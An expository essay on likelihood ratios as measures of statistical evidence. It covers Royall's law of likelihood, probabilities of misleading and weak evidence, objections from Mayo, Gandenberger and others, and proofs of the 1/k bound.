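# Likelihood ratios as evidence: how often they mislead or stay weak, and what changes when both models are wrong

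## The likelihood ratio and the three possible results

A likelihood ratio compares two hypotheses by the probabilities they assign to the same data. If one hypothesis gives the observed data a probability of 0.6 and the other gives it 0.2, the ratio is 3, and the data favour the first hypothesis by a factor of 3. Statisticians have built hypothesis tests on this ratio since the 1930s. A smaller group of statisticians and philosophers treat the ratio itself as the measure of statistical evidence. The biostatistician Richard Royall developed that position most fully, in the 1990s and 2000s.

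A likelihood ratio may strongly favour the wrong hypothesis, or it may favour neither hypothesis strongly enough to be useful. Royall assigned a probability to each outcome, and these probabilities are well behaved when one of the two hypotheses is true. In much applied work, though, both hypotheses are simplifications and neither is true, so the probabilities may lose some of these good properties.

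### Models, hypotheses and likelihoods

The lecture notes *Statistics, Likelihood and Evidence* (Rohde, 2004) define a probability model as a collection of probability distributions, often indexed by an unknown number called a parameter. The analyst treats the observations as if one of these distributions had generated them. Suppose 17 patients take a drug and each recovers with the same unknown probability θ, independently of the others. The model is then the set of binomial distributions for the number of recoveries, one for each value of θ between 0 and 1.

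A simple hypothesis, such as "θ = 0.2", specifies a single probability distribution for the data. A composite hypothesis, such as "θ is greater than 0.2", allows more than one. The likelihood of a simple hypothesis is the probability it assigns to the observed data, or the probability density if the measurements are continuous. It is not the probability that the hypothesis is true. A likelihood means little on its own, because any particular long sequence of results is improbable under every hypothesis that allows for chance. The likelihood ratio, L1/L2, therefore compares two models by dividing the likelihood of model 1 by the likelihood of model 2.

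If 9 of the 17 patients recover, the likelihood ratio for θ = 0.8 over θ = 0.2 is exactly 4. But the likelihood of θ = 0.5 is 22 times that of θ = 0.8 and 89 times that of θ = 0.2. The better of two hypotheses can still be a poor one, and the ratio between them doesn't show this.

Composite hypotheses cause a different difficulty because they give the data no definite probability. Rohde considers five trials with no successes. The data favour θ = 1/4 over θ = 1/2 by a factor of 7.6, and θ = 1/2 over θ = 3/4 by a factor of 32. But we can't say whether they favour θ = 1/2 over the composite hypothesis "θ is either 1/4 or 3/4" without some further rule for weighting or choosing among the values. The probability of the data is 0.237 if θ is 1/4 and 0.001 if θ is 3/4, and the probability under θ = 1/2, 0.031, lies between them. Simple hypotheses are the place to begin because their likelihood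 ratios need no such rule.

### The law of likelihood

The law of likelihood turns this arithmetic into a theory of evidence. The philosopher Ian Hacking proposed it under that name in *Logic of Statistical Inference* (1965). His chapter on it, *The law of likelihood* (2016 in the current edition), opens with a scholar editing a fragment of a Ciceronian manuscript. The scholar finds a kind of grammatical blunder that classical authors seldom made and medieval copyists often did, and guesses that the fragment comes from an unreliable source. For Hacking, this guess is better supported because the blunder is more probable if the source is unreliable than if it is reliable.

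Royall put the law at the centre of his book *Statistical Evidence* (1997). In the form now usual it has two parts:

- An observation is evidence supporting hypothesis 1 over hypothesis 2 if hypothesis 1 gives it the higher probability, that is, if L1/L2 is greater than 1.
- The size of L1/L2 measures the strength of that evidence.

*A Law of Likelihood for Composite Hypotheses* (2009) credits both parts of the law to Hacking, but Hacking's own summary of the 1965 book is more cautious. According to that summary, the law allows only comparisons, of the form "the data support this hypothesis better than that". A measure of the degree of support comes four chapters later, with a stronger postulate that Hacking called the principle of irrelevance. Hacking's law also covered guesses about future events. *St. Augustine's question* (2022), an essay critical of the law, gives the example of a coin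 known to land heads nine times in ten, where the proposition that the next toss will be heads is better supported than the proposition that it will be tails. Royall's theory of evidence concerns data already in hand and relies mostly on the second part of the law, which is about strength. Philosophers and statisticians still dispute both parts.

### A diagnostic test and three questions

Royall's standard illustration is a medical test, which Rohde works through in detail. The test is positive with probability 0.95 if a person has a certain disease and 0.02 if they do not. When a patient tests positive, the physician might conclude that the patient probably does not have the disease, that the patient should be treated for it, or that the result is evidence of the disease. All three conclusions can be correct together, even though they seem to conflict, because they answer different questions.

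What the physician should believe depends on how common the disease is among such patients. By Bayes' theorem, the odds of disease after the test equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio. Suppose one person in a thousand has the disease. Among 100,000 people tested, 100 have it and 95 of those test positive, while 1,998 of the 99,900 healthy people also test positive. The probability that a person with a positive result has the disease is 95/2,093, or 0.045, so the patient is probably healthy. This is true whenever the prior probability (the probability before the test) is below about 0.0206.

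Whether the physician should treat the patient also depends on the prior probability of illness and the harm each mistake would do. If the odds that the patient is ill are about 1 to 21, treatment minimises the expected loss only if leaving a sick person untreated is more than 21 times as harmful as treating a healthy one. That may well be true of a cheap antibiotic against a fatal infection, but it may not be true of major surgery.

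The remaining question is how to interpret the result as evidence, which depends on neither the prior probability nor the consequences of a decision. The likelihood ratio for disease over no disease is 0.95/0.02 = 47.5, so the result multiplies the odds of disease by 47.5 whatever the prior. A physician who started from a prior probability of 0.001 should move to 0.045, and one who started from 0.3 should move to 0.95. Strong evidence for a hypothesis can therefore leave it improbable, as it does for the first physician.

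Rohde compares the ratio to a unit of heat, which raises the temperature of a given quantity of water by the same amount anywhere. Likewise, a ratio of 5 multiplies the odds by five in any problem. It is less clear whether that makes a ratio of 5 the same amount of *evidence* in any problem, and *Measurement of Statistical Evidence* (2022) recounts that Hacking came to doubt it.

### Adding up evidence and choosing a threshold

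Suppose the patient takes a second test of the same kind, with errors independent of the first test's, and the result is also positive. Probabilities of independent events multiply, so the ratio for both results together is 47.5 × 47.5, about 2,256. With a prior probability of 0.001, the probability of disease is 0.69.

Products of many such factors are awkward to handle, and statisticians usually work with the natural logarithm of the ratio. Each positive test contributes 3.86 to the log-likelihood ratio and the pair contributes 7.72. For n independent observations x1, ..., xn, with f1 and f2 the probability functions of the two models,

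log(L1/L2) = log[f1(x1)/f2(x1)] + ... + log[f1(xn)/f2(xn)].

A sum of zero means the data favour neither model, and a negative sum means they favour model 2. Sums of independent terms are very well understood in probability theory, so we can work out in advance how the ratio is likely to behave.

Royall decided how large a ratio must be to count as "strong" by comparing it with a case simple enough for intuition. One urn contains only white balls, and in another, half the balls are white. Somebody picks an urn out of sight and draws balls from it, returning each ball before the next draw. The probability of drawing a white ball is 1 from the all-white urn and 1/2 from the mixed one, so each white ball doubles the ratio in favour of the all-white urn. Three white balls in a row give a ratio of 8, and five give 32. Without any reason to expect the mixed urn, most people would begin to suspect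 the all-white urn after three and would be fairly sure of it after five.

Royall therefore proposed 8 as the benchmark for "fairly strong" evidence and 32 for "strong". Dividing the logarithm of any other ratio by the logarithm of 2 gives the equivalent number of white balls, so the positive test, with a ratio of 47.5, is equivalent to a little more than five and a half. The benchmarks are conventions, and some writers use 20. Once an investigator has chosen a threshold, k, it stays the same however many observations come in, whereas the cutoff in a conventional hypothesis test must be adjusted as the sample grows to hold one error rate fixed.

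### Three results and two kinds of error

With a threshold k greater than 1, a comparison of two models can end in any of the following ways:

- L1/L2 is at least k, which is strong evidence for model 1.
- L1/L2 lies between 1/k and k, which is weak evidence.
- L1/L2 is at most 1/k, which is strong evidence for model 2.

*Errors in Statistical Inference Under Model Misspecification* (Dennis, Ponciano and colleagues, 2019) sets out the error probabilities for this scheme. If model 1 is true, M1 is the probability of misleading evidence, which is a ratio of 1/k or less and so strong evidence for the wrong model, and W1 is the probability of a ratio between 1/k and k. M2 and W2 are the corresponding probabilities if model 2 is true, in which case misleading evidence is a ratio of k or more. Under either model, the probability of strong evidence for the true model is 1 − M − W.

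For example, suppose a trial succeeds with probability 0.75 under model 1 and 0.5 under model 2, and an investigator plans ten independent trials with k = 8.

| Successes in ten trials | L1/L2 | Result | Probability if model 1 is true | Probability if model 2 is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 or 10 | 19 or more | strong for model 1 | 0.244 | 0.011 |
| 5 to 8 | 0.24 to 6.4 | weak | 0.736 | 0.612 |
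| 0 to 4 | 0.08 or less | strong for model 2 | 0.020 | 0.377 |

M1 is 0.020 and M2 is 0.011, so the experiment will rarely mislead. But it will usually be inconclusive, because W1 is 0.736 and W2 is 0.612. The values differ between the two models, and there is no general reason for them to be equal.

The choice of k shifts risk from one kind of error to the other. A negative result on the diagnostic test has probability 0.05 in a sick person and 0.98 in a healthy one, a ratio of 19.6 in favour of health. With k = 8 the negative result counts as strong evidence and misleads about 5% of the time when the person is sick. With k = 32 it counts as weak, so the test can no longer give strong misleading evidence about a sick person. The price is that a healthy person now gets a weak result 98% of the time. A positive result clears both thresholds, and it misleads about 2% of the healthy people whichever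 of the two the physician has chosen. (For two simple hypotheses, one of them true, M cannot exceed 1/k.)

M and W describe an experiment before anyone has seen its data. They help an investigator choose a sample size or decide whether a study is worth running. Once the data are in, the likelihood ratio measures the evidence. *Testing Hypotheses in Particle Physics* (2014) therefore advises physicists to use the probabilities of misleading evidence only for planning, and to compute them at standard values of the ratio. A patient who tests positive has a ratio of 47.5. The figure of 0.02 is a property of the test and would have been the same if the patient had tested negative.

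### The average ratio, and models that are wrong

In the ten-trial example each success adds log(0.75/0.5) = 0.405 to the log-likelihood ratio, and each failure adds log(0.25/0.5) = −0.693. If model 1 is true, successes come three times in four, and the average contribution of a trial is

0.75 × 0.405 + 0.25 × (−0.693) = 0.131.

At that rate, the log-likelihood ratio takes about 16 trials on average to reach log 8 (2.08). Ten trials were too few, which is why the values of W are high. If model 2 is true, each trial contributes −0.144 on average, and the sum drifts the other way, towards model 2.

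These averages are instances of the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one distribution approximates another. If g is the true distribution of the data and f is a model of it, the divergence K(g, f) is the average of log(g/f) per observation over data from g. It is zero when f and g are the same distribution and positive otherwise. In the example, K(f1, f2) is 0.131 and K(f2, f1) is 0.144. They differ because the first averages over data from f1 and the second over data from f2, which is why mathematicians do not call the divergence a distance.

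The definition does not require that any model under study be true. An investigator can ask which of two models has the smaller divergence from g even when neither divergence is zero. *Evidential Analysis*, a recent treatment of normal linear models, describes the aim of the analysis as inferring which model more closely resembles the mechanism that generated the data.

A model is misspecified when it cannot match g at any value of its parameters, so that K(g, f) stays above zero even at the best value. This can happen when the analyst leaves out a relevant variable or assumes the wrong shape for the errors. A comparison is misspecified when both of its models are misspecified.

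## Does the likelihood ratio measure evidence?

Royall offered three arguments for the law of likelihood, which measures evidence by the likelihood ratio. First, everybody accepts the same kind of reasoning when the outcome is certain, and the law extends it to uncertain cases. Second, the ratio is the factor by which data change the odds between two hypotheses. Third, a large ratio seldom favours the wrong hypothesis. Each argument rests on assumptions, and most objections to the law come from cases where one of those assumptions fails.

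### What the three arguments prove

Suppose hypothesis A implies that a strip of test paper must turn red, and hypothesis B implies that it cannot. If the paper turns red, B is false, and the observation clearly supports A over B. The observation had a probability of 1 under A and 0 under B. Royall's law extends this reasoning to less extreme probabilities. If the probabilities were 0.6 under A and 0.2 under B, the observation would still support A, because it was more probable under A.

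This is a good argument for the first part of the law, which concerns the direction of the evidence, but a weaker one for the second part, which concerns its strength. We could instead measure strength by the difference between the two probabilities. The difference is positive whenever A predicts better, and it also reaches its maximum in the deterministic case. But the two measures disagree elsewhere. Probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2 have the same ratio as 0.006 and 0.002, while the differences are 0.4 and 0.004.

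Bayes' theorem gives a reason to prefer the ratio of the likelihoods to their difference, because we update the odds by multiplying them by the ratio, as in the diagnostic test. The difference alone doesn't determine how the odds change. Royall thought that Bayesians were therefore committed to the law. The philosopher Deborah Mayo, one of his main critics, quotes him in *Error Probing Tools versus Logics of Evidence* (2018) as holding that a Bayesian who rejects it undermines his own position.

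Bayes' theorem proves that data with a likelihood ratio of 47.5 multiply the odds by 47.5. Describing the data as "evidence of strength 47.5" requires a further decision about what counts as evidence. The theorem also assumes that each hypothesis has some chance of being true. An investigator who regards both models as simplifications gives each a probability of zero, so there are no odds to multiply.

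Royall's remaining argument is about errors. When one of two simple hypotheses is true, M is at most 1/k, or about 3% for k = 32. This bound doesn't depend on prior probabilities, but it holds only if the investigator named both hypotheses in advance. The best-known objection to the law concerns an investigator who did not.

### The trick deck

Royall described the objection himself. Somebody shuffles an ordinary-looking deck of cards and turns over the top one, which is the ace of diamonds. This card has probability 1/52 if the deck is normal and 1 if the deck consists of 52 aces of diamonds, so it favours the trick deck by a factor of 52, well above Royall's benchmark for strong evidence. Any other card would have favoured a deck of 52 copies of that card by just as much. So even when the deck is normal, the first card always gives strong evidence for some trick deck over a normal one.

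This does not contradict the 1/k bound. If the investigator chooses the all-aces-of-diamonds hypothesis before drawing a card, a normal deck produces the misleading ratio only when the ace of diamonds comes up. This has probability 1/52, which equals the bound for k = 52. The probability of a misleading ratio rises to 1 if the investigator sees the card first and then chooses the hypothesis to match.

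Royall accepted that the law has this consequence, and thought that people who find it disturbing are confusing evidence with belief. Suppose a person gives a probability of 0.02 to the deck being a trick deck, divided evenly among the 52 kinds. The odds in favour of a normal deck over the aces-of-diamonds deck are then 2,548 to 1. Drawing the ace of diamonds reduces them to 49 to 1, so the person should still think the deck is normal. The factor of 52 is correct for this pair of hypotheses, but the draw leaves the probability of a normal deck at 0.98 because it also rules out the other 51 trick decks.

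Mayo thinks this answer misses the problem. If the deck is normal, the probability of finding a ratio in favour of some trick deck is 1, and in her view a method that is sure to find evidence against a true hypothesis has not tested it. She assesses evidence by severity. A claim has passed a severe test if the test would probably have given a less favourable result had the claim been false. The trick-deck hypothesis has a severity of zero, because some such hypothesis was bound to fit perfectly.

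Mayo also gives several reasons for not leaving the matter to prior beliefs. Two research teams may arrive at the same hypothesis in different ways. The first names it before a trial, while the second searches the results until it finds something that fits. The prior probability and the likelihood ratio are the same for both teams, yet Mayo wants to give the first team's finding more credit. Explanations that people invent after the fact can also be very convincing, so people may not assign them a prior low enough to discount them. She cites the physician Ben Goldacre's complaint that medical journals still publish trials whose researchers changed the outcome of interest after seeing the data, and that some journals defend the practice.

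Her main reason is that a low prior faults the hypothesis, when the problem is how the evidence was produced. Her blog post *Why the Law of Likelihood is bankrupt* (2014) describes a Texan who fires at the side of a barn and then paints a target around the holes. We may doubt that he is a good shot, but his evidence is bad because his method would have made the results look equally good if he were a bad shot.

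Mayo is right that readers of a result need to know how the investigator chose the hypotheses. A reader who sees a ratio of 52, and assumes that the investigator named both hypotheses beforehand, will think that such a report misleads at most one time in 52. But if the investigator chose the trick deck after seeing the card, the report misleads every time the deck is normal. The ratio is still correct as a comparison of those two hypotheses, and somebody who knows how the investigator chose them, and who has reasonable priors, can use it without being misled. But the ratio alone is an incomplete report, because it leaves out how the investigator chose the hypotheses.

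The statistician George Barnard remarked that there is always a rival hypothesis like the trick deck, namely "that things just had to turn out the way they actually did". For any sequence of n coin tosses, for example, the hypothesis that this exact sequence had to occur has a likelihood 2 to the power n times that of the hypothesis that the coin is fair.

Michael Lew, commenting on Mayo's post, proposed a rule to exclude such rivals. On his reading, the law applies only to hypotheses within the same statistical model, and the "sure thing" hypothesis belongs to a different model with more parameters. He developed the point in *The likelihood principle does not entail a 'sure thing', 'evil demon' or 'determinist' hypothesis* (2015). Another commenter asked what prevents an investigator from enlarging the model until it contains both hypotheses. Lew replied that the enlarged model might not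 give definite probabilities for all its parameter values. That may be true in some problems, but not in the card example, where a list of one normal deck and 52 trick decks is a definite model. Lew's rule would also forbid comparisons between separate models, which scientists often want to make.

### Judging a single hypothesis

A second group of objections concerns what the ratio leaves out even when the investigator has chosen the hypotheses fairly. The law of likelihood only covers comparisons between hypotheses. Royall held that observations cannot be validly interpreted as evidence about a single hypothesis, and he considered this restriction a merit.

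In Royall's example, 9 of 17 patients recover. A conventional significance test compares the hypothesis that the recovery probability θ is at most 0.2 with the hypothesis that it is greater than 0.2. If θ is 0.2, the probability of nine or more recoveries is only about 0.003, so the test rejects the first hypothesis. Royall objected that the second hypothesis includes θ = 0.9, and that the data favour 0.2 over 0.9 by a factor of 22. Under the law of likelihood, then, the observations are not strong evidence for "greater than 0.2" over "at most 0.2".

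Mayo replies that Royall has misread the conclusion of the test. Rejecting "θ is at most 0.2" means inferring that θ exceeds 0.2 by some amount, not that it is as large as 0.9. She agrees that the data are terrible evidence for 0.9. Her reading is closer to what a medical researcher would want to know, which is whether the new treatment works better than the old one. Royall can list the likelihood ratios for many pairs of values, which would show that values near 0.5 have the highest likelihoods, but he cannot combine those ratios into a verdict on "greater than 0.2" without weighting the values.

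The restriction to comparisons causes more trouble when all the hypotheses are in doubt. Suppose a coin gives 50 heads in a row and then 50 tails in a row. The tosses are plainly not independent, because the data contain only two unbroken runs, while a hundred independent tosses with 50 heads would contain about 51. Yet if two models both assume independence, the data favour the one with a probability of heads of 0.5 over the one with 0.75 by a factor of about 1.8 million. This ratio only compares the two models, so it can't show that the assumption they share is false.

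Fletcher (2013), in *Model Verification and the Likelihood Principle*, argues that comparative methods cannot in general detect such failures, because a better hypothesis may lie outside the set the investigator considered. To check the set, an investigator assumes that the model is correct, works out how some statistic (the number of runs, for example) would then vary, and sees whether the observed value is improbable. This requires the probabilities of results that did not occur, which the likelihood ratio does not use.

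Some defenders of likelihood methods reply that it is nearly always better to write down an explicit rival. For the coin, the rival would be a model in which each toss tends to repeat the previous one, and the likelihood ratio would favour it enormously. Fletcher accepts that the reply is coherent, but an investigator who follows it gives up judging whether the set of rivals is adequate. He quotes the statistician George Box, who granted that the first man he met in the street was a million times more likely to be called John Smith than Jeremiah Hezekiah Bramblebottom, but could infer little from this about his chance of meeting a John Smith.

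Fletcher also uses Royall's deterministic argument against him. If a hypothesis implies that the test paper cannot turn red, and the paper turns red, the hypothesis is false whether or not anyone has thought of a rival. Deterministic reasoning therefore includes judgements about single hypotheses as well as comparisons. If we can legitimately extend the comparisons to uncertain cases, we should expect to be able to extend the judgements about single hypotheses too.

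The objection is correct, but it limits the law rather than refuting it. An investigator can use a likelihood ratio to judge which model fits better, but needs other tools to judge whether either fits well. Allan Birnbaum, whose 1962 work did much to make likelihood central to the theory of evidence, explicitly confined his argument to models whose adequacy was not in question.

### Guidance for belief and action

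The philosopher Greg Gandenberger doubts that a measure of evidence is much use if it cannot guide belief or action. In *Why I Am Not a Likelihoodist* (2016), he argues that there is no good way to get such guidance from likelihoods without prior probabilities. Frequentist methods control error rates and Bayesian methods give the probability of a hypothesis. Likelihood methods on their own do neither, so he concludes that they are not a real alternative to the other two. An earlier paper, *Why I Am Not a Methodological Likelihoodist* (2014), sets out minimal requirements for any rule that ties commitment to evidence and proves that no rule using likelihoods alone satisfies them.

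Tokhadze (2022), in *Likelihoodism and Guidance for Belief*, explains the difficulty with an example close to one of Gandenberger's. A machine holds ten tickets and selects some of them, either at random, with an even chance for each ticket, or by a fixed rule that selects the same tickets every time. On the first run it selects tickets 0, 4, 6 and 8. The probability of this result is 1/1,024 if the machine selects at random and 1 if it always selects those four tickets. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1,024 in favour of that rule, yet it would be absurd to conclude that the machine follows it, since any result would have favoured some rule just as strongly.

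Suppose our policy is to believe A over B whenever the likelihood ratio reaches r, with the same r for every pair of hypotheses. For any r, a machine with enough tickets is a counterexample to this policy. Tokhadze replies that r need not be the same for every pair. If the threshold for this machine lies between 1,024 and 1,024 squared (about a million), the first run would not justify belief in the fixed rule, but a second run with the same four tickets would, which seems right.

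The reply works, but only because a threshold that varies sensibly from case to case amounts to a set of prior odds. By Bayes' theorem, A becomes more probable than B when the ratio exceeds the prior odds of B over A. Suppose we give random selection a probability of one half and divide the other half evenly among the 1,024 possible rules. The prior odds of random selection over any particular rule are then 1,024 to 1. One run makes the odds even, and a second identical run makes them 1,024 to 1 in favour of the rule.

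Tokhadze's positive proposal relies on prior odds. He argues that scientists can often judge two theories to be about equally plausible, for example from their simplicity and past predictive success, without being able to say how probable either one is. They can then use the likelihood ratio to decide which theory to regard as more probable. This requires much less than a full set of priors and may be realistic for two well-developed theories, but it would not help with a hypothesis that somebody made up to fit the data.

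Gandenberger is right that likelihoods alone cannot guide belief, but Royall never thought they could, which is why he separated the question of evidence from the questions of belief and action. The philosopher Elliott Sober, whom Tokhadze quotes, advises investigators who have no defensible priors to "change the subject" and report only the evidence. Vieland (2016) similarly treats measuring evidence as a separate problem, to solve before asking how the result should inform decisions. This separation is reasonable if somebody else will later combine the ratio with priors and the consequences of each decision, but an investigator who must decide now needs more than the ratio.

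### Measuring evidence by change in probability

The statistician Michael Evans would use a different measure. He counts data as evidence for a hypothesis if they raise its probability, and as evidence against it if they lower it. His measure, the relative belief ratio, is the probability of the hypothesis after the data divided by its probability before, so a value of 1 is the boundary between evidence for and against.

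The 17 patients show how the two approaches differ. Suppose θ can only be 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8, and each value has a prior probability of one third.

| θ | Probability before | Probability after 9 of 17 recover | Relative belief ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.333 | 0.011 | 0.03 |
| 0.5 | 0.333 | 0.947 | 2.84 |
| 0.8 | 0.333 | 0.043 | 0.13 |

The likelihood ratio favours 0.8 over 0.2 by a factor of 4, and the relative belief ratios for the two values differ by the same factor. But Evans's measure also shows that the data are evidence against both values, which Royall's theory cannot express. Evans also handles the trick deck well, because the probability of a normal deck in the earlier calculation was 0.98 both before and after the draw, so by his measure the card is no evidence against a normal deck.

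The disadvantage is that the result depends on the prior probabilities and on which hypotheses are in the list. If we remove 0.5 from the table and give the other two values a probability of one half each, the probability that the true value is 0.8 rises from 0.5 to 0.8, so the same nine recoveries are now evidence for that value. The positive result in Royall's diagnostic test multiplies the probability of disease by 45 if that probability was 0.001, but by only 3.2 if it was 0.3. The likelihood ratio is 47.5 in both cases. Royall valued the likelihood ratio because physicians who disagree about the prior can still agree on it.

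Evans also objects to benchmarks such as 8 and 32. Using them assumes that a given ratio means the same in every problem, and he knows of no theory that supplies such a universal scale of evidence. Hacking raised a similar worry in 1972, in a passage that Mayo reproduces. In his example, an army captures an enemy tank with serial number 2176 and knows that the numbers start at 1. If every tank was equally likely to be captured, the likelihood ratio for a total of 2,176 tanks over a total of 3,000 is 3,000/2,176, or about 1.38. A physicist who makes one measurement with normally distributed error can get the same ratio, for example if the measurement equals one hypothesised value and is 0.8 standard deviations from the other. Hacking saw no reason to say that the support was the same in both cases.

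A defender of the ratio can reply that it multiplies the odds by 1.38 in both cases, and that this is all "the same" means. That reply is adequate for an investigator who will go on to use Bayes' theorem, but it doesn't help one who wants to know whether 1.38, or 8, is large enough to act on or to publish. Frequentist statisticians have long said that deciding this requires error probabilities.

### Error probabilities once the data are in

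Royall used M and W to plan studies but thought they had no bearing on how to interpret a ratio after the experiment. But Egon Pearson and Jerzy Neyman, the founders of modern hypothesis testing, wrote in 1930 that to separate small ratios from large ones, "we must know how often such values appear" when the hypothesis under test is true. *BREAKING THE LAW! (of likelihood)* (2014), another of Mayo's blog posts, uses the passage to argue that a ratio has no clear meaning until we know this frequency.

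The dispute is sharpest over experiments that have no fixed size. Suppose measurements come from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and an investigator tests whether the mean is zero. After each measurement the investigator checks whether the sample mean is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero, the usual 5% criterion, and stops as soon as it is. Mayo gives the probability of reaching this criterion when the true mean is zero:

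| Measurements taken, at most | Probability of a "significant" result |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 0.19 |
| 50 | 0.32 |
| 100 | 0.38 |
| 1,000 | 0.53 |
| no limit | 1 |

The same 169 measurements give the same likelihood ratio for any two values of the mean, whether the investigator decided when to stop during the study or fixed the sample size in advance. The decision to stop depended only on the data, so it contributes the same factor to both likelihoods and cancels. David Cox and David Hinkley nevertheless thought the result should count for less if the sample size wasn't fixed. They held that statisticians should avoid procedures that, for some possible value of the parameter, would lead to misleading conclusions most of the time.

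At a meeting in London in 1959, the statistician Peter Armitage told Leonard Savage, a leading Bayesian, that anyone who ignores the stopping rule will be misled. Savage answered that when two fixed values of the mean are compared, the probability of a likelihood ratio above r in favour of the wrong one is less than 1/r, even with optional stopping. Mayo calls this a sleight of hand, because Armitage was asking about testing a mean of zero against every other value.

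Savage's result and Mayo's complaint are both correct. If the investigator compares zero with whichever mean fits the data best, the ratio reaches 8 as soon as the sample mean is 2.04 standard errors from zero, and an investigator who keeps collecting data is certain to reach that point. If the investigator names a rival mean at the start, the probability of ever reaching 8 when the true mean is zero is at most 1/8. The danger comes from choosing the rival to fit the data, as in the card example, and optional stopping makes it worse.

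The likelihood principle also provides a theoretical argument for ignoring the design. It holds that two sets of data carry the same evidence about a parameter if their likelihoods are proportional at every value of the parameter. Birnbaum derived it in 1962 from two principles that most statisticians accept. One is that an investigator may reduce the data to a summary that keeps all the information about the parameter. The other is that if a coin toss decides which of two instruments to use, the evidence depends only on the instrument used. *The likelihood principle does not entail a ‘sure thing’, ‘evil demon’ or ‘determinist’ hypothesis* notes that Mayo has argued the derivation is invalid and that Gandenberger has published a new proof. Evans rejects the conclusion because it requires declaring many more pieces of evidence equivalent than the two premises do. Birnbaum later turned away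 from the likelihood approach because it did not let him control the probability of an erroneous interpretation.

Gandenberger (2012), in *Evidential Meaning and Methods of Inference*, accepts Birnbaum's conclusion about what data mean as evidence but denies that it obliges anyone to give up frequentist methods. A statistician might agree that the stopping rule makes no difference to the evidence and still have good reasons to prefer a procedure that seldom leads to mistakes. This seems right, and it makes the dispute smaller than it first appears. Readers of a scientific report usually need both Royall's ratio, which describes the data in hand, and an error probability, which describes the procedure that produced them.

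### P-values and severity as probabilities of misleading evidence

The numbers that the two sides report are closely related. A P-value is the probability, if the tested hypothesis is true, of a result at least as extreme as the observed one. Suppose model 1 is the tested hypothesis, and write l1/l2 for the ratio that the investigator actually obtained. If we rank results by how strongly they count against model 1 in favour of model 2,

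P = probability that L1/L2 is at most l1/l2, if model 1 is true.

This is the definition of M1 with 1/k replaced by l1/l2, so P equals M1 when k = l2/l1, the strength of the observed evidence for model 2. Dennis and colleagues therefore interpret the P-value as a probability of misleading evidence, with the threshold set after the experiment instead of before it.

In the ten-trial example, the success probability is 0.75 under model 1 and 0.5 under model 2. If four trials succeed, the likelihood ratio is 12.6 in favour of model 2. If model 1 is true, the probability of evidence at least this strong for model 2 is the probability of four or fewer successes, which is 0.020. This is both the P-value for model 1 and M1 with k = 12.6.

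Severity uses the same kind of probability, but the model under which we calculate it depends on the claim. Four successes favour model 2, so we calculate the probability that the result would have been less favourable to model 2 if model 1 were true, which is 1 − 0.020 = 0.980. Nine successes would instead favour model 1, with a ratio of 19.2. If model 2 is true, the probability of nine or more successes is 0.011, which is M2 with k = 19.2, so the severity for model 1 is 0.989. Dennis and colleagues also describe severity as one minus a probability of misleading evidence under model 2, but their formula sets k to the ratio in favour of model 2. To match Mayo's definition when the claim is model 1, k must be the ratio in favour of model 1.

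Severity also applies to composite claims, which Royall's theory excludes. With nine recoveries among 17 patients, the claim "θ is greater than 0.2" has a severity of 0.997, because there would very probably have been fewer recoveries if θ were 0.2. The claim "θ is greater than 0.5" has a severity of exactly 0.5, and "θ is greater than 0.8" has a severity of 0.003. These figures fit Mayo's remark that the data were good evidence of some improvement and terrible evidence of a very large one.

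A P-value is a probability of misleading evidence, but it cannot replace the likelihood ratio as a measure of evidence. Dennis and colleagues point out that it depends on the sample size and on how the ratio varies under model 1, but not on how the ratio varies under model 2. Suppose two models specify different means for normally distributed data with a known standard deviation, and the sample mean lies 2.04 standard errors from the mean under model 1, in the direction of model 2. The one-sided P-value for model 1 is 0.021. If the two hypothesised means are two standard errors apart, the data favour model 2 by a factor of 8. If they are six standard errors apart, the P-value is still 0.021, but the sample mean is closer to the mean under model 1, and the data favour model 1 by a factor of more than 300. In the second case, an investigator who looked only at the P-value would reject model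 1 even though the data support it over model 2.

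## The 1/k bound on misleading evidence

Royall's argument that a large likelihood ratio seldom favours the wrong hypothesis rests on a theorem he called the universal bound. When one of two simple hypotheses is true, the probability that the ratio favours the other by a factor of k or more is at most 1/k, for any two distributions and any sample size. The bound is 0.125 for k = 8, 0.05 for k = 20 and 0.031 for k = 32. There are two short proofs.

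### Two proofs

Royall's proof adds up the probabilities of all the outcomes that would mislead. Suppose model 2 is true, and let S be the set of outcomes for which L1/L2 is at least k. For every outcome x in S, f1(x) is at least k times f2(x), so f2(x) is at most f1(x)/k. Adding these inequalities over the whole of S gives

M2 = P2(S) ≤ P1(S)/k ≤ 1/k,

where P1 and P2 are probabilities under the two models. The last step holds because P1(S) cannot exceed 1. Exchanging the models gives the same limit for M1. Rohde (2014), in *Pure Likelihood Methods*, proves the bound for continuous measurements in the same way, with integrals in place of sums.

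The middle term explains why M is usually well below the bound. P1(S) is the probability of strong evidence for model 1 when model 1 is true, so a misleading result in favour of model 1 is at most 1/k as probable as a correct one. In the earlier example of ten trials, with success probabilities of 0.75 under model 1 and 0.5 under model 2, P1(S) is only 0.244, and dividing by 8 gives 0.031. M2 is even lower, at 0.011, because the two results in S have ratios of 19 and 58, well above 8.

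The other proof uses an average. In the same example, each success multiplies L1/L2 by 0.75/0.5 = 1.5 and each failure multiplies it by 0.25/0.5 = 0.5. If model 2 is true, successes and failures are equally probable, and the average factor is exactly 1. The same is true of any two simple hypotheses. Over data from model 2, the average of L1/L2 is

Σ f2(x) × f1(x)/f2(x) = Σ f1(x) = 1,

because f2 cancels and the probabilities of all outcomes under model 1 add up to 1. (If model 2 rules out some outcomes that model 1 allows, the sum omits them and the average is below 1, which does no harm to the bound.)

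A quantity that is never negative and averages 1 cannot often be large. If L1/L2 reached 8 with probability greater than 1/8, those outcomes alone would contribute more than 8 × 1/8 = 1 to the average, and no negative values could bring it back down. The same reasoning, known as Markov's inequality, shows that the probability of the ratio reaching any positive k is at most 1/k.

The ratio of the false model to the true one usually falls as data accumulate, but its average stays at 1 because a few rare results give large ratios. After ten trials, the middle result, five successes, gives a ratio of 0.24. Ten successes has a probability of 1/1,024 and gives a ratio of 58.

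The cancellation works only because the data come from f2, the distribution in the denominator. If they come from another distribution g, the average likelihood ratio is the sum of g(x)f1(x)/f2(x), which may be greater than 1, and the bound can then fail.

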